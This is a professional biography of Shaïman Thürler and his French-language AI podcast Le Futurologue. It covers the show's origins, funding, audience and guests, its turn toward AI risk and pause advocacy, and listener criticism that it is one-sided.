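# Shaïman Thürler and Le Futurologue: a professional biography

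## Who Shaïman Thürler is and how Le Futurologue began

Shaïman Thürler is the Swiss creator and host of Le Futurologue, a French-language YouTube channel and podcast about artificial intelligence (AI). The show consists mostly of long conversations with a single guest, often a researcher, writer or entrepreneur. Its own description, on the commercial podcast directory Rephonic, lists interviews, debates and analyses on the issues that AI raises. Thürler also works as a public speaker.

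A *futurologue* is a person who practises futurology, the study of possible futures, especially those that new technology may bring. Several other terms recur on the show. AI risk means the harms that AI may cause, from fraud and disinformation to the loss of human control. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much of the debate about it concerns general AI (*IA générale* in French), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though usage varies. Sorbonne University's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), a notice about a French radio programme, describes general AI as AI that could surpass humans and leaves open whether experts share a definition. People who want to reduce the risks tend to work on alignment or AI governance. Alignment means making an AI system pursue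 the goals its designers or users intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

The podcast directories that list Le Futurologue give no information about Thürler's education or his work before the show.

### The founding

Thürler started the podcast in about 2021. Rephonic listed it as four years old in late December 2025, but that figure is rounded, so the podcast may have started some months earlier or later. Two Apple Podcasts reviews, also four years old at that point, fit the date. Thürler posted one of them from Switzerland under the name Shaïman, with an introduction as the podcast's creator and a request for ratings and reviews to make the work more visible.

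The other early review came from a Swiss listener, who praised the show's guests as leaders in their professions and its information as precise and well sourced. The listener also urged people to subscribe to the YouTube channel. So Thürler was already interviewing guests in the podcast's first months, and the YouTube channel existed by then. The channel may well be older than the podcast.

### From the "main channel" to the studio

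Alongside the interviews, Thürler made videos for what the show notes (the text published with each episode) call the "main channel". The best evidence of how the two formats developed is a question-and-answer episode whose chapter list appears on MyPodcastData, another podcast directory. One question was whether Thürler planned to keep making videos for the main channel, which suggests that the interviews had taken over much of the work by then. The next was about "Antoine Daniel syndrome", a reference to a French YouTuber. According to the notes, this is when a creator wants each video to be better than the last and ends up paralysed by how complicated the next one has become.

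Listeners also asked how Thürler prepares a podcast, and one observed that he now recorded in a studio. MyPodcastData gives no date for the question-and-answer episode, but lists it above an interview about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) that includes a chapter on the dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The newspaper sued in December 2023. If the list runs from newest to oldest, as podcast feeds normally do, the question-and-answer episode dates from 2024 or later, and Thürler was recording in a studio by then.

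The other seven episodes in the run are interviews. Each lasts more than an hour, and several come close to an hour and a half. Thürler divides each conversation into chapters, many of them phrased as plain questions, and asks every guest for "a message to humanity". This is the last chapter in six of the interviews. In the seventh, on existential risk, three more topics follow it.

### The wider futurist period

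The oldest interview in the run has little to do with AI risk. According to the show notes on MyPodcastData, Thürler's guest was an entrepreneur who had founded twenty-three technology companies, created the first internet access provider in France, and was a pioneer of connected objects (everyday things with an internet connection) and of the Minitel, the terminal French households used to go online before the web.

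The notes reproduced by MyPodcastData omit the guest's name, but the biography closely matches that of Rafi Haladjian. Nouvel Hay's short profile *Rafi a une idée* (October 2022) credits Haladjian with some twenty start-ups and calls the entrepreneur the father of connected objects because of Nabaztag, an internet-connected rabbit. It also reports that Haladjian was launching an audio application, Juice, with Stéphane Dadian and Arié Selinger. Thürler's guest came to discuss the same product.

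The interview was about the "postweb". Haladjian (assuming the match is right) had written a book, *Tentative d'épuisement de l'avenir du futur*, roughly "An Attempt to Exhaust the Future of the Future". It traces the relationship between people and knowledge from medieval libraries to the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world. In the book, Haladjian predicts an imminent major revolution in our relationship to information and calls what comes next the "postweb".

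Thürler examines that prediction in a sensible order. About twenty-three minutes in, he and the guest discuss whether culture is becoming personalised. They then turn to whether the postweb means the end of the web, how it bears on "infobesity" (an excess of information), and whether anyone should welcome it. Juice has its own chapter of about eight minutes, which starts only after the fifty-three-minute mark. The rest of the hour covers the state of the internet of things and the route from the postweb to the metaverse. Going by the chapter list, most of the episode dealt with the larger forecast, even though the guest had a product to launch.

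The conversation already covered AI, though as a business opportunity. In 2022 Nouvel Hay described Juice as a service that gathers news, podcasts and other audio content and has synthetic voices read it. Its founders believed that audio had missed out on "web 2.0", the shift towards websites built on users' own material. Thürler's show notes instead describe the application as a "generative audio" platform and the entrepreneur's way into AI. The interview probably took place in late 2022 at the earliest, so Thürler was still covering the future of technology in general a year or more after starting the podcast.

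The next interview in the run ranges even more widely. In *Polarisation, Complotisme et Bitcoin* ("Polarisation, Conspiracy Thinking and Bitcoin"), Thürler spoke with Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher in AI safety who also runs the popular science channel Science4All. They covered:

- transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits;
- effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good;
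- political polarisation and scepticism;
- lobbying by large technology companies;
- cryptocurrencies and the blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which they run.

There was even a chapter on the superiority of YouTubers, a subject on which host and guest both had an interest to declare.

After Hoang, Thürler interviewed the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, who studies how people relate to digital technology. The interview combined general futurology with the later focus on AI. Thürler asked whether people should be kind to machines and whether the law should ban "lovebots" and "deathbots", chatbots that play a romantic partner or someone who has died. They also discussed screen addiction and the return of film cameras. The next four interviews in the run all deal with AI and its dangers. Hoang returned for one of them, this time to talk only about AI.

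### How Thürler pays for the show

Le Futurologue draws on donations and sponsorship. In the show notes on Rephonic, Thürler asks for financial support through PayPal, Tipeee (a French platform for tipping creators) and Patreon (where supporters usually pay a monthly subscription). He also invites listeners to join him on YouTube, Facebook and the chat platform Discord.

The sponsor is Hostinger, which sells web hosting and tools for building websites. Of the four newest episodes that Rephonic listed in late December 2025, three had notes that opened with a 10 percent Hostinger discount for anyone who used the code FUTUROLOGUE. Such codes let an advertiser count the customers a show brings in. The notes for the newest episode began instead with a link to Thürler's website as a speaker, which the other three also included. Speaking may therefore be another source of income, although the notes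 give no fees or other amounts.

Studio recording adds to the costs. In the question-and-answer episode, a listener asked whether the studio was too expensive and whether Thürler could make the finances work. The chapter on this question runs about five and a half minutes on MyPodcastData, nearly twice as long as the chapters on the main channel's future and podcast preparation combined. Thürler closed the episode by reviewing the whole project and its future.

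### Output and audience

By late December 2025, Thürler had published 113 podcast episodes, and Rephonic listed the show as weekly. Over the podcast's four years, however, he averaged about one episode every two weeks, so either the pace picked up later or the show took long breaks.

Le Futurologue appears to be most popular in France, where it ranked 38th in the technology category of Apple Podcasts. It ranked 108th in Belgium and 186th in Switzerland, Thürler's own country. It also ranked 93rd in Mexico, which suggests that a show may not need many listeners to enter a national chart in a single category. Its average rating was 4.6 out of 5, but from only 52 ratings, and people who rate a podcast tend to feel strongly about it.

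Rephonic also lists five podcasts that share listeners with Le Futurologue. They include Philosophie pour tous ("Philosophy for Everyone"), the critical-thinking programme Méta de Choc, and Thinkerview, which is known for long interviews on politics and society. None of the five is mainly about technology, so Thürler seems to reach people who follow ideas and current affairs more than people who work in computing.

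By contrast, MyPodcastData's *Related Shows Based on Content Similarities* places Le Futurologue near Isaac Arthur's *Science & Futurism*, the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Doom Debates, which is about whether AI will destroy humanity. The list is automated and also includes a podcast about hiking the Appalachian Trail, so it is weak evidence.

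## The turn to AI risk: interviews, public speaking and advocacy

Thürler made AI risk the main subject of Le Futurologue between about 2023 and 2024. MyPodcastData lists the episodes in order but without dates, so these dates are inferred from the episodes' contents. One guest had co-founded the European Network for AI Safety, which connects safety researchers across Europe. Its launch notice, *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, gave the date of a first event as Wednesday 5 April, which fits 2023, so Thürler probably recorded that interview in spring 2023 or later. The deepfake interview came next. It covered the dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI, so it probably dates from the last days of 2023 at the earliest. The next episodes were a second interview with Lê Nguyên Hoang, an episode on Pause IA (a French group that campaigns for a pause in developing the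 most advanced AI) and the question-and-answer episode.

In a Rephonic review from about 2024, a listener in France described AI as the show's main topic, which supports this timing. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made AI a mainstream subject, so Thürler may partly have been following public interest.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms

Several of the interviews deal with harms that people already face. The interview with Serge Tisseron is about emotional attachment to machines. In his notes, Thürler calls Tisseron the undisputed authority on "cyberpsychology" and mentions his seat on the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy.

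Thürler and his guest discussed machines for more than fifty minutes before moving on to screens and photography. Thürler began with why the distinction between humans and machines matters and how other cultures see it. He then asked how to reduce anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings and intentions to things that lack them. Next he asked whether people should be kind to machines, and the discussion that followed lasted almost eleven minutes, the longest chapter in this part of the conversation. Politeness to a chatbot may keep up good habits towards people, but it may also encourage anthropomorphism by strengthening the illusion that the chatbot has feelings.

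Thürler and Tisseron discussed deathbots for about seventeen minutes, across two chapters. The first dealt with a ban and also covered "lovebots". The second was about the beliefs deathbots might create. Later, Thürler asked whether the alarm about screens was a moral panic.

The deepfake interview has a more alarming title, *Les Deepfakes Menacent Le Monde* ("Deepfakes Threaten the World"). Thürler asked the journalist Gérald Holubowicz whether the law should ban deepfakes, then whether anyone can detect them and why detection is not enough. Detection is probably not enough because forgers can adjust their methods until a detector misses them, and a false video can reach a large audience before anyone checks it. People can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In the last part of the interview, Thürler and Holubowicz discussed whether news organisations should be the guarantors of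 truth.

Hoang's second interview was about recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which videos or posts a person sees next. He has a professional interest in them since, according to the notes, he co-founded and chairs Tournesol, a participatory research project that aims to make such algorithms democratic. He also runs Calicarpa, which offers training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems, and sits on the data and AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange. His channel, Science4All, had 240,000 subscribers when Thürler wrote the notes.

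After five minutes on the "dark side" of these algorithms, Thürler asked whether they might be beneficial. He and his guest then compared "fake news" with "mute news", Hoang's term for important information that gets too little attention. An algorithm can do this second kind of harm without promoting any false claims, by filling people's screens with other content.

Thürler then raised the main disagreement between Hoang and many existential-risk researchers. He contrasted "super AI" with recommendation AI, and asked when AI would reach human level and why anyone should focus on recommendation algorithms. The case for Hoang's focus is that these systems already influence what billions of people read and watch. However, a future AI that escaped human control could do irreversible damage. The two concerns overlap, since a public without reliable information will find it harder to agree on rules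 for more powerful systems.

The longest chapter, at over twenty minutes, covered cybercrime, the conflict between competitiveness and security, and the "presumption of non-compliance". Under that principle, regulators would treat an AI product as breaking the rules until its maker showed otherwise. Usually, regulators or victims have to prove a fault. Reversing that burden would give companies a strong reason to test products before release, but it would also slow them down, and competitors in countries without the rule could move ahead.

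Thürler also asked what Hoang would do in the place of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and whether people should stick to a consensus message about AI. They spent more than nine minutes on the second question. It matters to anyone who talks about AI risk in public, because a moderate message may win more allies, but someone who expects a catastrophe may feel that it misleads people.

### Existential risk and the case for a pause

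Thürler had done an interview on existential risk before the one on deepfakes. The guest was probably Jonathan Claybrough. MyPodcastData's copy of the notes omits the name but describes a former telecommunications and software engineer turned AI safety researcher. The guest had co-founded the European network and sat on the board of EffiSciences, a French organisation that promotes research on major world problems.

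Claybrough fits this description well. FOSDEM's *Jonathan Claybrough* (2024), a speaker profile for an open-source software conference in Brussels, describes Claybrough as a software engineer who moved into AI safety and works with both organisations. *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, an appeal for a new group in the city, lists Claybrough as a board member of both the network and EffiSciences. However, Claybrough is not among the nine people thanked in the network's launch notice for their part in the effort.

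In the interview, Thürler and the guest spent about ten minutes on the existential risk of automation, another eight on why it is hard to reduce, and then more than twenty on solutions, including whether there was reason for optimism and what resources the work would need.

A chapter of about four and a half minutes covered "alignment vs governance". The two compete for people and money, but each depends on the other. Alignment researchers may find a way to make AI systems safe, but that achieves little if companies can ignore it. Governments can require companies to prove that a system is safe, but companies can't comply without a reliable way to prove it.

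After the customary message to humanity, Thürler asked whether AI systems would align themselves. If they did, much of the safety work discussed in the previous hour would be unnecessary. He also asked about AI capabilities that the public cannot access, and whether developers should make their models open source. Claybrough's talk at FOSDEM in February 2024 was also about the risks and benefits of open-source AI models, which makes the identification a little stronger. Open models let outside researchers look for flaws and give small companies an alternative to the largest suppliers. However, anyone can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

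The Pause IA episode was more openly political. Thürler and his guest discussed the group's actions and demands in at least two chapters. Thürler then asked whether a pause was feasible, but they spent less than four minutes on the question, a short time for what may be the hardest objection to the proposal. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and so does a country. A pause therefore needs an agreement that covers all the leading developers and a way to check that they comply. Thürler had also asked Hoang about a pause, and that exchange was nearly as brief.

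The rest of the conversation was about the dangers of AI. Thürler and the guest spent seven and a half minutes on the claim that AI systems are more persuasive than humans, then discussed cybercrime and whether a point of no return was near. Pause IA's co-founder Maxime Fournes makes a similar case in delaware's *AI*, an episode of an IT company's podcast. He talks about cybersecurity, the manipulation of information and AI that escapes control, and suggests that the risks could be as devastating as the atomic bomb. Fournes may have been Thürler's guest, but another member of the group could have made the same points.

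Thürler's episode also had a chapter on the dangers of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone that some people in the AI industry favour as an answer to job losses. The next chapter was on the "autocracy" of large technology companies, so the worry may have been that people without work would depend on whoever controlled the money. After a chapter on "the stages of AI denial", Thürler asked how to keep hope.

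He later interviewed Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, about the risks of AI. In late December 2025, the notes for the show's fourth most recent episode on Rephonic linked to that interview. Thürler presumably considered it a good introduction for people who had found the show through another topic.

By then he was also looking for guests outside safety research. The guest on the newest episode was presumably Le Précepteur, who makes popular French programmes about philosophy, since the episode notes link to his YouTube channel and new book.

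### The question-and-answer episode

Thürler discussed his own views at greatest length in the question-and-answer episode. The notes list the questions but not his answers, which are in the recording.

The first question was what motivates Thürler to get up and work every morning. A listener then asked for his "Bayesian bet", a personal estimate that he could revise as new evidence came in, on when general AI would arrive and what might happen next. The following question was about the best ways to reduce the risks, which depend partly on that date. Someone who expects general AI within a few years has reason to favour measures that work quickly, such as emergency regulation, while someone who expects it in several decades can put more faith in basic research. Thürler spent about thirteen minutes on these two questions, and longer on each than on any other listener question.

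He also gave almost ten minutes to six subjects on which he had changed his mind:

- suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering;
- meditation;
- Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that teaches people to concern themselves with what they can control;
- the "banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for terrible acts by ordinary people who do not think about what they are doing;
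- osteopathy, a manual therapy;
- free will.

None of the six changes of mind is directly about AI. Suffering-focused ethics comes closest, because it affects how a person compares possible disasters. Someone who holds such a view might fear a future full of suffering more than human extinction, which many other people who study existential risk regard as the worst outcome or close to it. Thürler spent about three minutes on this change of mind, more than on any of the other five. The chapter titles do not show whether he moved towards these views or away from them.

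### Speaking, debates and organisations

Thürler has also argued about AI as a guest on other shows. PodcastAI's listing for *Esprit IA*, a French podcast about AI, includes a 53-minute episode with Le Futurologue from 30 April 2025, titled *L'IA est un risque mortel pour l'humanité* ("AI Is a Deadly Risk for Humanity"). The podcast may have chosen this wording to attract listeners, since other episodes had equally dramatic titles, including one on a medical revolution that "nobody is talking about" and one on surviving mass unemployment caused by AI. *Esprit IA* covers the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, so Thürler was probably addressing some people who did not already share his concerns.

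Later in 2025, in the notes for one of his own episodes, he invited listeners to hear an interview and a debate he had done on "Alexandre's" podcast. Alexandre is probably a first name, and may be that of the guest on Thürler's episode. The podcast could be *Esprit IA*, but PodcastAI describes that show's host only as "a passionate expert" and lists a single appearance by Thürler among the episodes from April to July. In the debate, Thürler would have had to defend his own position, whereas in interviews he usually asks the questions and the guest has to defend one.

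Thürler's show notes link to his website as a public speaker (*conférencier*), but they do not list any talks or mention a position at Pause IA, EffiSciences or any other organisation. He gave Pause IA a long and apparently sympathetic hearing, but journalists and podcasters regularly do this for groups they do not belong to.

His work still has much in common with organised efforts to inform the public about AI risk. The creator of The Flares, a French channel, has used the project-funding website Manifund to seek money to cover the subject. The channel had nearly 80,000 YouTube subscribers and eight million views. According to Manifund's *Expanding Francophone Awareness of AI Safety Through The Flares*, very few established French-language creators make serious and accessible programmes about advanced AI for a broad audience. An applicant has a reason to describe the field as nearly empty,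 but if the claim is roughly right, Thürler is one of a small group.

Another project tries to reach people through creators who already have a large audience. The Manifund application *Scaling AI Safety Awareness via Content Creators* reports that the applicants spent about twenty hours advising the French YouTuber Ego on a video, checking facts and refining arguments. The video drew more than four million views in its first months. One such video can reach far more people than a specialist podcast is likely to, while Thürler's long interviews leave time to raise objections and go into detail with people who are already interested.

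### Reviews and the charge of one-sidedness

Rephonic displays five written reviews of the podcast. The three favourable ones are from its first year or so, before AI risk became its main subject. One is the Swiss listener's praise for the guests and sourcing, another is a short thank-you from Belgium, and the third is a five-star review in which Thürler himself asks for reviews. The two critical reviews, from about 2024, give the show two stars and one star.

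Most people who rated Le Futurologue liked it, so these two reviews don't show that listeners turned against the show. Its 52 ratings average 4.6 stars, which is about 21 stars short of a perfect total, and these two reviewers account for seven of those. Thürler's own five-star rating makes almost no difference to the average.

The two-star review contains the more substantial criticism. The reviewer found the subject interesting but called both the guests and the questions heavily slanted. The reviewer said that Thürler concentrates on the negative side of AI, that his approach is ideological rather than scientific, and that nearly all the guests are opposed to AI, "like the host". The one-star reviewer mostly criticized the style, calling the show often depressing and its tone sleep-inducing.

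In the question-and-answer episode, a listener also complained that the channel focused too much on AI's dangers and neglected its potential. Thürler gave the complaint its own chapter and spent almost two and a half minutes on it.

Thürler's choice of guests partly supports the charge of one-sidedness. After Tisseron, he interviewed an existential-risk researcher, a journalist about the threat from deepfakes, a critic of recommendation algorithms, and someone to discuss a campaign for a pause. None of these episodes was mainly about what AI might do for medicine, science or education. Thürler also invited Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and entrepreneur known for books on AI and transhumanism, whom the two-star reviewer names as the one exception to the slant. Inviting him did not balance the guest list, but it shows that Thürler was willing to talk to someone outside the usual circle.

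The complaint about slanted questions is weaker. Thürler asked Hoang whether recommendation algorithms might be beneficial, asked Tisseron about moral panic, and asked in the Pause IA episode whether the group's central demand was feasible. A sceptical listener would want him to ask these questions. The chapter titles do not show how hard he pressed for answers.
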